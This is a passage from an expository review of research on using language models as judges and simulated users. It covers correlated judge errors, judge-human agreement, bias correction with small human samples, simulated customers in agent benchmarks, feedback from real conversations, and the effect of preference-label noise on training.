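n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With ρ = 0, nine judges count as nine, and with ρ = 1 they count as one.

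Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise that above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

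The panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. These tasks are quite different from judging chatbot answers, but Kohli also tested a set of pairwise preferences and found 2.0 effective votes.

Adding a judge from a new model family helps more than adding a new prompt for a model already on the panel. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, used a panel of 21 judges, each a different combination of model and prompt. It reports an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, and estimates that the whole panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes. The panel did outperform each of its members, so voting still had some value.

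In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested how well a panel of models can stand in for the spread of human opinion. They compared the share of judges choosing each label with the share of people who chose it. A panel of 32 models came as close to the human shares as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would, depending on the dataset. The researchers estimated that an unlimited number of similar models would raise this only to between 2.4 and 4.0 people. In panels of five or seven, they could increase both variety and accuracy by replacing one or two of the strongest models with weaker ones that made different errors.

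#### When judges agree with each other but not with people

Judges share errors, so their agreement is poor evidence that they are right. Mukherjee and colleagues compared how five judges and three human raters scored answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between the scores of two judges, of two people, and of a judge and a person.

| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person |
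|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two criteria, which the paper classes as subjective, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58 and 66 per cent of the level found between people. On task quality, where raters could check whether the answer met stated requirements, the judges' agreement with people was 88 per cent of that level.

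Averaging the judges' scores helped on all three criteria, but not equally. On task quality, the average of two judges tracked a pair of human raters as well as the third rater did. On the subjective criteria, all five judges together fell short of the third rater, and so did the researchers' projection for an unlimited panel. That projection is based on only five judges, and for hallucinations it is very close to the human level, so it doesn't establish that larger panels can't reach that level.

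A small study of the Thai bar exam shows how LLM judges can agree with one another by taking the same side where human examiners are split. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 answers. In a few answers, the candidate had reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, and the marking rules did not cover that case. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave 1 or 2. Of the 26 models, 22 scored in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the third examiner's strict reading. On all 15 answers, three leading models had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 among themselves, while the examiners had 0.36. Alpha alone would make the three models look more reliable than the examiners, though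 the evidence that the models lean one way comes from one strict examiner and a handful of answers.

In the advertising study, Ai and colleagues compared a panel with a model trained on human preferences. The two versions in each comparison had the same answer and advertisement, and differed only in where the advertisement appeared. People answered six questions, such as which version read more naturally and which they preferred overall, and could call a tie. The table shows how often each judge matched the human verdict on conversations kept out of training. Random guessing would match 33 per cent of the time.

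| Judge | Ad marked as sponsored | Ad not marked |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight frontier models | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Majority vote of all eight | 47.9% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 50.5% | 55.8% |

The frontier models' combined vote was no better than the best single model, and a small model that started far behind overtook both after training. Voting could not remove the frontier models' shared bias, because nearly all of them preferred the advertisement at the end of the answer. People agreed when it was marked as sponsored, but when it was unmarked they preferred it late in the answer, before the end. The small model also learned to recognise when people see no difference. With unmarked advertisements, it recognised 53 per cent of human ties, while the frontier models recognised between 3 and 38 per cent. Some of its lead therefore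 comes from learning how these raters used the tie button, which helps predict their choices but has little to do with taste in advertising.

### Shared error in simulated survey answers

None of these studies shows how much of the shared error stays constant from one case to the next, which matters because a constant error cancels out when cases are compared. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) measured that share for simulated survey respondents. Six language models from four families answered 60 questions from international opinion surveys. They answered repeatedly as a randomly chosen person from each of 12 countries, and Zerhoudi compared their answers with the real survey results.

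The study distinguishes a level, which is the share of people in one country who choose an option, from a contrast, which is the difference between two countries' shares. Suppose 40 per cent of Germans and 30 per cent of Japanese people choose an option, but the simulators estimate 55 and 45 per cent. Both levels are 15 points too high, but the contrast is still correct at 10 points. If the simulators had estimated 55 and 35 per cent, the levels would be too high by 15 and 5 points, and the contrast would be 20 points, twice its true size.

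The six simulators shared 58 per cent of the variance in their errors. Zerhoudi defines the shared part as the simulators' average error, which would account for about 17 per cent of the variance even if the six erred independently. Of the shared part, 65 per cent was the same in every country and so cancelled in contrasts between countries. The rest, 21 per cent of the total variance, varied by country and stayed in those contrasts, along with each simulator's own errors.

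#### Why many contrasts were still wrong

Cancelling the constant part of the error reduced the average error only from 19.9 points for levels to 16.6 for contrasts. A contrast between two countries removes the error they share but combines the remaining errors of both.

Zerhoudi counted an estimate as valid if it was within 10 points of the truth, allowing for uncertainty in both the survey and the simulation. Of 14,388 contrasts, 20 per cent were valid, 32 per cent were invalid, and the data were insufficient to classify the remaining 48 per cent. When every question was given equal weight, 63.7 per cent of the classified contrasts were invalid.

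When researchers have no human answers, disagreement among the simulators can warn them of a bad estimate, and it does so better for contrasts than for levels. Given one invalid and one valid estimate, the simulators disagreed more about the invalid one 87 per cent of the time for contrasts and 71 per cent for levels. Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the simulators share, because moving all six estimates up by 15 points leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Contrasts contain less of this shared error. Even so, sending the 20 per cent of contrasts with the most disagreement to people would have cut the invalid share of the rest only to 54.8 per cent.

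Human answers from other countries improved the estimates more. Zerhoudi calculated the simulators' average error on each question in seven countries and subtracted it from their estimates for the other five. The average error in those five fell from 19.4 to 12.9 points. Subtracting the average error for an unrelated question instead raised it to 24.6, so the improvement came from knowing the simulators' bias on each specific question.

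#### From opinions to judgements of text

A model judge's errors also cancel when they affect two systems equally. If a judge gives every system one point too many, each system's average score is too high, but the gaps between systems and their ranking don't change. If it overrates diverse citations, the error cancels only between systems that cite equally diverse sources. Pairwise comparison already removes the effect of a tendency to score every answer too high, so the remaining errors are tied to differences between the answers.

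The percentages describe how six models guessed the opinions of national populations, so they do not carry over to assessing a text the models can read. Zerhoudi also warns that a simulator's bias may vary between the systems it is used to compare, and cites a simulated search user that overstated success mainly where real users found little. In an exploratory test on conversations asking for a donation, all the simulators overstated people's engagement, and again estimated differences more accurately than absolute levels. The error correlations Kohli found are more direct evidence about judges, and they support the same conclusion.

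### Subtracting the bias with a small human sample

Prediction-powered inference applies the same idea to evaluation. A judge gives verdicts on a large set of comparisons, people label a small random sample of the same kind, and the difference between judge and people on that sample gives an estimate of the judge's bias. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states the correction as

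corrected rate = p − (1/m) Σ (Jᵢ − Hᵢ).

Here p is system A's win rate according to the judge on the large set, and m is the number of comparisons in the human sample. For each comparison in that sample, J is 1 if the judge chose A and 0 if it chose B, and H is the person's choice, coded the same way. The corrected rate is right on average, whatever causes the bias.

Suppose the judge picks A over B in 62 per cent of 10,000 comparisons. People then label another 200, and the judge picks A in 124 of them. In 36 of the 200, the judge picks A and the person picks B, and in 12 the reverse happens. The estimated bias is (36 − 12) / 200 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points, so A's corrected win rate is 62 − 12 = 50 per cent, level with B.

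The 50 per cent estimate has a margin of error of about 6.7 points either way. The 200 human labels alone would have given the same estimate with a margin of 6.9 points, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts added almost no precision. The judge disagreed with people on 24 per cent of the sample, which makes the estimate of its bias nearly as uncertain as a direct human estimate. A refined version of the method gives the judge less weight when its verdicts match people's poorly, and would make the estimate about as precise as one from 280 human labels alone.

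With unlimited judge verdicts, the refined version makes m human labels as informative as m / (1 − r²) human labels would be without the judge, where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. If the judge and people each choose each system half the time, r is twice their agreement rate minus 1.

| Agreement with people | r | What 200 human labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0.36 | about 230 |
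| 75% | 0.50 | about 270 |
| 85% | 0.70 | about 390 |
| 95% | 0.90 | about 1,050 |

The first row is realistic for chatbot preferences, since *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 matched 68.3 per cent of human votes. The third row corresponds to the familiar MT-Bench figure, which excludes ties. The last row is unattainable in many of the cases that matter most. According to Kohli's explanation of a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. This limit applies to developers who test their newest model with an older or equally capable one.

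*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that correcting a judge with only a few human labels sometimes does worse than using those labels alone, and sets a minimum of 15. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a corrected judge beats a purely human evaluation only for some combinations of error rates. Choosing the sample well can reduce the number of labels needed. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends collecting more human ratings on the kinds of item where the judge predicts people poorly. After comparing several procedures, *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) advises first using the judge's scores to organise a simple human sample, and adding further corrections only if they improve the result enough to be worthwhile.

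The correction fixes the average but not the individual verdicts. In the example, it shows that A's true win rate is closer to 50 than 62 per cent, but not which of the judge's 6,200 verdicts for A were wrong. That is enough for someone ranking finished systems, although they will need new human labels whenever a system with a different style joins the comparison. A developer who trains on the verdicts would still be training on biased labels.

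## Raters, users and simulated users

Premise 5 is that the raters in an agreement study represent the users. Raters and users may be similar people, or even the same people on different days, but their situations differ. Users have their own goals and know things that aren't in the conversation, such as who will read the report they're working on. A bad answer hurts them, perhaps weeks later. They are using their own time and can leave whenever they like. Raters get the goal from a task sheet, see only the text, lose nothing if the answer fails, and are paid to finish.

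This makes little difference when the question is whether some code runs, but more when the answer has to suit a particular person. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) had 107 paid participants work with nine AI assistants on maths problems or documents they had picked themselves. In 186 cases, two participants happened to write about the same topic with the same assistant. They rated the assistant differently in 78.5 per cent of these cases, and by more than one point out of ten in 41.9 per cent. In 12 of 34 such pairs in maths tutoring, one participant reached the right answer and the other didn't.

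### What finished transcripts leave out

Most agreement studies give the judge a finished conversation in which a person wrote the user's messages. A user simulator has to write those messages, and each one affects what the assistant does next. High agreement on finished transcripts therefore can't show that a model would behave like a user, or that it would judge its own conversation as a user would.

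Dou and colleagues' data show how much this matters. The table gives the correlation between GPT-4o's ratings of conversations with the assistants and the real participants' ratings. In the first row, GPT-4o rated the participants' own conversations. In the other two, it rated new conversations in which it also played the user.

| Who talked to the assistant | Maths tutoring | Document writing |
|---|---|---|
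| Real participants | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Simulated user without a profile | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simulated user with a profile | 0.77 | 0.70 |

The rater is the same in every row, so the drop comes from the simulated conversations. Without a profile, the simulated tutoring student wrote about 90 words per message, while real participants wrote about 16.

### Simulated customers and people playing customers

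*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares simulators with people on tau-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark described earlier. The researchers recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 airline and shop tasks, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. Three separate groups covered the full set of tasks. Then 31 language models played the same customers, with GPT-5.2 as the service agent throughout. After each conversation, the participants filled in a survey on whether the task had succeeded and what the agent was like to deal with.

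The researchers combined the results into a User-Sim Index, the average of six scores out of 100. Four of these compare behaviour. For a feature such as the share of polite messages, with rate M for the model and H for people, the score is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 per cent of its messages and people were polite in 15.3 per cent of theirs, which gives a score of 48. The fifth part compares the agent's success rate with simulated customers to its success rate with human customers at five levels of difficulty, and the sixth compares survey ratings. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of any simulator.

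| Part of the index | People with each other | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information given per message | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Agent's success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Survey ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| **Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** |

Style accounts for over 40 per cent of the shortfall and success rates for about 4 per cent. The agent succeeded with people 63.6 per cent of the time, while most general-purpose simulators gave it a higher rate, up to 77.8 per cent. An error of 14 points in the success rate lowers the index by only about two points, so the 4 per cent figure doesn't show that the simulator is nearly good enough for someone who only wants to know how often the agent succeeds.

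The simulators made the agent's job easier. Short messages made up 1.0 per cent of GPT-4o's messages, compared with 29.0 per cent of people's. Simulators also tended to volunteer names, email addresses and order numbers that a person would wait to be asked for. When a conversation went badly, people complained, while simulators more often politely tried something else.

GPT-5.1 also tended to rate conversations more favourably than the people who had taken part in them. Its scores were higher by 55 per cent of the scale for the agent's human-likeness and by 18 per cent for the overall experience, but slightly lower for whether the task had succeeded. No outside human raters read these transcripts, so some of the gap may come from reading a conversation instead of having it.

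More capable models did not reliably make better simulators. Outside the GPT series, a model's Chatbot Arena rating was a poor predictor of its index. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, higher than the much stronger GPT-5 at 72.4. Four models trained specifically to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave, some features moved closer to people's, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on 50 tasks.

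Improving one kind of realism does not always improve another. *MirrorBench* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how human the simulated messages were separately from whether the task succeeded. Simulators that LLM judges rated as realistic could still differ from people in how varied their vocabulary was, and the realism scores depended on which model was judging.

The participants in Zhou and colleagues' study were also playing assigned roles. They had no real flight to catch and couldn't decide that the trip wasn't worth the trouble. The human score of 92.7 measures how closely one group of role-players resembled another, and real customers might differ from both.

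#### Which people the simulator resembles

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Lost in Simulation*, with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each participant completed four of 18 shop tasks with GPT-4o as the service agent. The researchers chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, based on how often GPT-4o succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer.

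With American participants, the agent's success rates differed from its rates with simulated users by an average of 15.1 percentage points across the levels. The agent succeeded with 30.8 per cent of people on tasks where it had failed all five simulated runs, and with only 39.0 per cent on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five.

Part of the first gap comes from how the researchers picked the tasks. An agent that fails a task five times out of five may have been unlucky. If every underlying success rate were equally likely beforehand, the expected rate would be 14 per cent for a task with no successes in five attempts and 57 per cent for a task with three. Chance could therefore explain nearly half of the gap on the hardest tasks but very little of the gap on the moderate ones. With three tasks at each level, one unusual task could also move the result.

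The differences between groups of Americans are harder to explain away, because everyone drew from the same tasks.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

The difference in success rates remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It reached 19 percentage points among people over 55, though the second group had only 22 participants of that age. Success rates for younger participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria ranged from 43.5 to 46.2 per cent, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

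The agent's success rate also depended on the simulator. Across all 115 shop tasks, it was 67.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 per cent with Sonnet 4.5. Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9 per cent of the failures with simulated customers, but only 24.5 per cent of those with people. A developer working from the simulated failures would spend too much time on the agent's execution and too little on misunderstandings.

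### Customers who can leave

Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, argues that studies that assign goals to role-players can't test whether a simulator loses interest as a real person would, because a role-player told to return a jacket will try to return it. Chen used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, mostly parents looking for a partner for an adult child. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment.

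Chen stopped 374 of the conversations at up to three points, gave a simulator the customer's profile and the conversation so far, and asked it to write the customer's next message. Another model then placed the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale from resisting to deciding to buy. Both messages followed the same history, so differences couldn't build up from one turn to the next. The table shows three of the five steps for customers who never bought.

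| Next message | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Considering the purchase | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| Deciding to buy | 4.3% | 4.3% |

The simulator produced interest where real customers had refused, though it didn't inflate sales. One parent had written "Busy", but the simulated parent asked how much the service cost. The gap was widest after the agent pitched the service, when 75 per cent of simulated customers considered buying, compared with 45 per cent of real ones. After a neutral question from the agent, the two rates were almost the same. A company comparing sales tactics on these simulated customers would overestimate how well the pitch works.

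Chen also told the simulator that it could be bored, curt or impatient. Its average error nearly disappeared, but the simulator still placed non-buyers 0.10 steps too high and buyers 0.19 steps too low. Chen concludes that the simulator had learned to act uninterested but not which users it should portray that way.

That conclusion sets too high a standard for the simulator. Two parents can have identical conversations up to some point and then make different decisions, because each knows how willing they are to pay and the transcript doesn't show it. Parents who are about to leave will tend to sound cooler than average, and those about to pay will sound warmer. Even a perfect simulator working from the transcript would therefore seem too keen compared with the first group and too cool compared with the second, which is the pattern Chen found after the new instruction. The simulator's overall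 lean before that instruction and the result for pitches are stronger evidence, because neither depends on knowing who eventually paid. Both still rely on a model to classify the messages, and Chen had no human check of those labels.

### Why a ranking can survive wrong scores

If a simulator scores every system one point too high, every score is wrong but the ranking is still right. The ranking can be wrong when the simulator's biases favor some systems more than others.

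Suppose real users give all the necessary details at the start of 40 per cent of conversations, and simulated users do in 90 per cent. Suppose also that three agents differ in how well they handle missing details.

| Agent | Success with full details | Success with details missing | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 74% | 79% |
| B | 90% | 50% | 66% | 86% |
| C | 60% | 40% | 48% | 58% |

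The simulator overstates all three success rates. It correctly ranks C last, but it ranks B above A because it rarely tests the skill at which A is better. A simulator with this kind of error still tends to rank systems correctly when they differ greatly in quality, but it may misrank them when the difference depends on how users behave.

Dou and colleagues' results are the best evidence that simulated users can preserve real users' rankings in practice. The correlations of 0.77 and 0.70 are between simulated and real users' average ratings across 27 groups, one for each combination of assistant and difficulty level or document type. A simulated tutoring conversation cost about 9 cents, compared with $5.33 for a real one. The profiles that helped described how a person writes and interacts, and for documents also what the person wanted. In tutoring, profiles with only the interaction style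 worked best.

The researchers drew each profile from the real conversation that the simulator was meant to match, so the simulator had information that a developer would lack for a new user. But profiles can be reused, and the researchers later tested 18 assistants with a fixed set. In document writing, 17 of the 18 received average interaction ratings between 8.82 and 9.10 out of 10. The simulated users clearly identified the one bad assistant, but very small differences determine the order of the other 17.

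A correlation can also look high because one part of the ranking is easy. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) repeated an earlier experiment, Rel-A.I., with language models in place of its 50 participants. The participants had read the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and chosen whether to rely on the answer or look it up. The experiment covered five subject areas and three levels of certainty, giving 15 rates of reliance.

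Qwen 32B's 15 reliance rates fell in nearly the same order as people's (rank correlation 0.88), but differed from them by 35.5 percentage points on average. When the AI sounded certain about a legal question, 83.3 per cent of people relied on it, while Qwen did so 5.5 per cent of the time. Most of the agreement on order came from how certain the AI sounded. People rely far more on answers that sound certain, and a rule that ignored the subject and predicted the average human rate for each level of certainty would have had a rank correlation of 0.94.

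Predicting how reliance differs between subjects was harder. The most accurate model in this probability test, Mistral Small, was off by 8.3 points on average, while assuming no difference would have been off by only 4.6. Wang and Hu tested no model larger than 72 billion parameters, so a frontier model might do better.

#### Imitating one person at a time

If people differ as much as the pairs in Dou and colleagues' study did, a simulator might do better by copying individuals. *PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gave models examples of one rater's earlier choices and asked them to predict that rater's next choices. The 32 trained raters had compared pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness or harmlessness, and could also choose "neutral". They had also watched replays of their own sessions and explained their choices aloud.

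The explanations helped most. With eight examples that included them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly predicted 58.1 per cent of a rater's harmlessness verdicts, up from 48.2 per cent without any examples. Its accuracy on helpfulness rose from 50.0 to 55.8 per cent. Examples from the same rater worked better than examples from someone else, so the models picked up something specific to that rater. Records of where raters clicked and how long they looked usually made the predictions worse.

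The gain was still small. Averaged over all the models and set-ups, the method did not significantly beat a rule that always guessed the rater's most frequent verdict. When a rater disagreed with the majority, the models predicted the exact verdict about 36 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. The raters were also judging other people's conversations, so even a perfect imitation would have supplied another rater rather than a user.

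### Feedback from real conversations

Developers can avoid role-playing by using what real users write. Someone who replies "make it shorter" gives feedback on the previous answer without filling in a form. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched 148,715 conversations between users and ChatGPT for such signals. GPT-4 labelled messages as satisfied or dissatisfied and found at least one signal in about 12.8 per cent of the conversations. Its agreement with human experts (a kappa of 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction) was similar to the agreement between people.

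Shi and colleagues turned the complaints into training pairs. In the main version, the worse answer in each pair was the one that had annoyed the user. GPT-4 summarised what the user seemed to want and wrote the better answer to match. Models trained on these pairs did better on tests of whether they met users' stated preferences. But the user never saw GPT-4's answer, so only the worse answer in each pair reflects a real reaction.

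Users' reactions are hard to interpret. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. More than half of these later messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. GPT-4o-mini found only 36 per cent of the feedback messages, and 39 per cent of those it flagged were not feedback. Praise was also unreliable, since some users in conversations from Chatbot Arena praised the model for going along with a harmful request, to encourage it to continue. Using the content of complaints to improve a model helped on the short questions of MT-Bench but not on longer, more complex tasks.

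Silence is even harder to interpret. About seven in eight of the conversations that Shi and colleagues searched had no clear signal, and a satisfied user who leaves looks the same as one who has given up. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) identifies this lack of definite negative examples as one of two main obstacles. The other is selection bias, since the people who react are not a random sample of users.

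Counting silence as failure and replies as success creates a different problem. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), responses selected to produce longer replies from users beat the baseline by 12 points with human annotators, but signals of this kind also tended to produce more controversial or unfriendly messages. A signal that combined length with joy in the user's reply halved the share of controversial messages, from 17 to 8.5 per cent. (A later section covers OpenAI's use of thumbs-up data in 2025.)

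Feedback from conversations is noisy, but with enough data and careful filtering it can compete with paid labels. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) extracted 186,000 examples and trained a reward model on them without any preference pairs. The model matched or beat conventional reward models, and it improved as the number of different users grew. This feedback also has an advantage that no rater can offer, because it comes from people who wanted the answer.

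### Why past tests do not certify a new one

Companies also observe real behaviour through A/B tests, in which they show randomly chosen customers one of two versions of a page or message and compare the responses. If simulated customers could predict the results, a company could try dozens of versions before showing any to real people. Łajewska and Mansour (2026), in *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, built simulated customers from behavioural data to predict the results of 40 A/B tests. A natural way to check a simulator is to run it on tests whose results are already known.

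Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, simulated 67 comparisons from past marketing tests at a large online shop. Each simulation used 1,000 agents, each with the profile of a real customer from the test. The simulator was right 70 per cent of the time about whether the new version would raise or lower the click rate.

The simulator predicted the direction of change correctly in 70 per cent of the 67 comparisons. Always predicting an increase would have been right in 57 per cent, only about nine fewer comparisons. The simulator also leaned towards predicting increases, which helped its score because most of the real changes were positive. The real tests were so noisy that repeating one would have given the same direction only 69 per cent of the time, which limited how well any simulator could score. Hut and Masoero conclude that the 70 per cent is not clear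 evidence that the simulator could tell good changes from bad.

The simulator also greatly overstated the size of the effects. The researchers corrected this by simulating customers' behaviour before each test and comparing it with what those customers had actually done. This reduced the squared error about 77-fold on 16 comparisons. But nobody had seen the new version then, so the correction could adjust only for how often customers click, not for how they respond to a change. Since most real effects were small, shrinking every prediction towards zero would have removed much of the error anyway.

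Even a better record on past tests wouldn't establish that a simulator can replace people in a new test, because it has to respond to the new change as they would. Hut and Masoero state one condition for this, which is that the customer's profile must contain everything that affects the response. They expect real profiles to fail this condition because a profile doesn't record what someone came to the site for that day. A missing factor may have made no difference in past tests of banner colours but still determine how customers respond to a new price.

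*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) takes a similar view of simulated participants in general, calling them "at best, partial proxies" whose validity depends on the domain, the outcome and the design of the study. Chen cites a 2026 analysis by Hullman and colleagues in which a model that predicts 90 per cent of answers correctly can still bias an estimate by around 30 per cent if its errors are correlated. Such errors can also vary between populations, as *Wrong Together* showed for opinion surveys.

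When simulated feedback agrees with people on past tests, that is evidence it will agree on similar new tests, but someone has to judge how similar they are. As a cheaper safeguard than repeating every test with people, Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers compare many agents on simulated users, then have people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard cases. If the agents rank differently with people, developers should not rely on the simulated ranking.

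## How much label error training can absorb

Premise 6 is that a judge accurate enough to rank finished systems is also accurate enough to train one, because a reward model can average out scattered mistakes. The arithmetic supports this if the judge's errors are random, but the developer needs more labels.

### The price of random errors

A labeller that reverses verdicts at random with probability e multiplies a preference's margin over an even split by 1 − 2e, as the formula under premise 4 showed. At e = 0.25, a 70 per cent preference for answer A becomes 60 per cent, halving the margin from 20 points to 10. Detecting a margin half as large takes roughly four times as many labels, because sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels.

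*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves a similar result for training a policy. With n labels, the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most an amount proportional to 1 / ((1 − 2e)√n). Keeping this limit the same therefore takes 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels as error-free labels would require.

| Labels reversed | Labels for A, if 70% prefer it | Labels needed |
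|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 1× |
| 10% | 66% | 1.6× |
| 25% | 60% | 4× |
| 40% | 54% | 25× |
| 45% | 52% | 100× |

Simulated labels are cheap enough to make up for a moderate error rate. At the prices Dubois and colleagues reported, 4,000 simulated training labels cost $24, while 1,000 human labels cost $300. At an error rate of 45 per cent, a developer would need 100,000 simulated labels, which would cost $600, twice as much as the human labels.

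Random errors also shrink the gaps between rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 70 per cent preference implies a reward gap of 0.85. Flipping a quarter of the labels at random reduces that preference to 60 per cent and the gap to 0.41. For a 95 per cent preference, the gap shrinks even more, from 2.94 to 0.97. Chowdhury and colleagues correct for this by changing the training objective so that the errors cancel out on average. Their correction requires the error rate, which developers rarely know and have to estimate by trying several values.

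The calculation assumes the labeller is equally likely to reverse any label. It fails when errors depend on content, as with the length bias described earlier, because more labels then only repeat the same mistake.

### Noise that researchers added on purpose

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured the damage from label errors. They trained small models to summarise Reddit posts and to give helpful answers in conversation. A much larger reward model defined the correct label for each pair, so the researchers could corrupt any share of the labels.

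Up to an error rate of 30 per cent, each 10-point increase in error lowered the trained model's win rate against its starting point by less than 10 points. Above 40 per cent, another 10 points of error could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at 45 per cent but did harm at 50. The steep drop near 50 per cent would be expected from the table above.

Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of label error: errors equally likely on every label, errors more common when the two answers were close in quality, and errors caused by random mistakes in each answer's score. All three did similar damage at the same error rate, so the researchers concluded that the rate matters more than the type. But none favours a particular kind of answer, so the conclusion doesn't extend to a judge that prefers, say, long answers.

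Later experiments also found that training tolerates random errors. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), people preferred a model trained with ordinary DPO to the model it started from 62.6 per cent of the time, even though 40 per cent of the labels were wrong. Methods that corrected for the errors raised this to between 67 and 69 per cent. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model trained with 25 per cent random errors scored 0.804 on the benchmark RewardBench, close to its score with clean labels. With entirely random labels it scored 0.532, about the same as guessing. The errors lowered scores more on difficult chat and reasoning questions than on safety questions.

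Training methods designed for random label errors can fail when the errors depend on content. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared random errors with errors that favoured shorter answers. Once 20 per cent of labels were wrong in favour of shorter answers, a training method built to resist noise did worse than plain DPO.

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) reports a similar result with simulated robots. The study tested an algorithm that detects and filters out random label errors. When the errors depended on what the robot was doing, algorithms with no filter did better in most settings. Such errors form a pattern, which makes them harder to tell apart from real preferences. There were exceptions, such as one walking task in which the filter coped better with errors linked to large differences in joint force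 than with random ones. The errors of models that judge images also resembled the kind that depends on what the robot is doing.

### What AlpacaFarm's noise did

Dubois and colleagues added random errors to AlpacaFarm's simulated feedback so that it would cause the same problems as human feedback. Five of their 13 simulated annotators used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used an older OpenAI model, Davinci003. Two of the GPT-4 prompts asked the model to prefer long or short answers. The human labels came from 16 crowdworkers, chosen from 34 because they agreed with the researchers on more than 70 per cent of a qualifying test.

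Reversing a quarter of the simulated verdicts at random should have reduced their agreement with the human majority from 65 per cent, nearly the human level, to about 0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25 = 57.5 per cent. Training on these labels still ranked the training methods almost exactly as human feedback did (the 0.98 correlation from the first section). Among the methods tested with both kinds of feedback, PPO came first and best-of-n sampling, which generates many answers and returns the one with the highest reward, came second.

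The noisy labels were much less useful for training a model that people would like. The table shows how often people preferred each model's answers to those of Davinci003. All the trained models used PPO.

| Source of the training labels | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| People | 55% |
| A single GPT-4 prompt, no added errors | 50% |
| No preference training (starting model) | 44% |
| 13 simulated annotators, a quarter of verdicts reversed | 43% |

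The labels that identified the best training method did not improve the model trained on them. This fits the random-error calculation, because Dubois and colleagues added errors without adding labels to make up for them. They did not test whether 40,000 noisy labels would have closed the gap. The added errors may not be the only cause, since most of the 13 annotators used weaker models than GPT-4.

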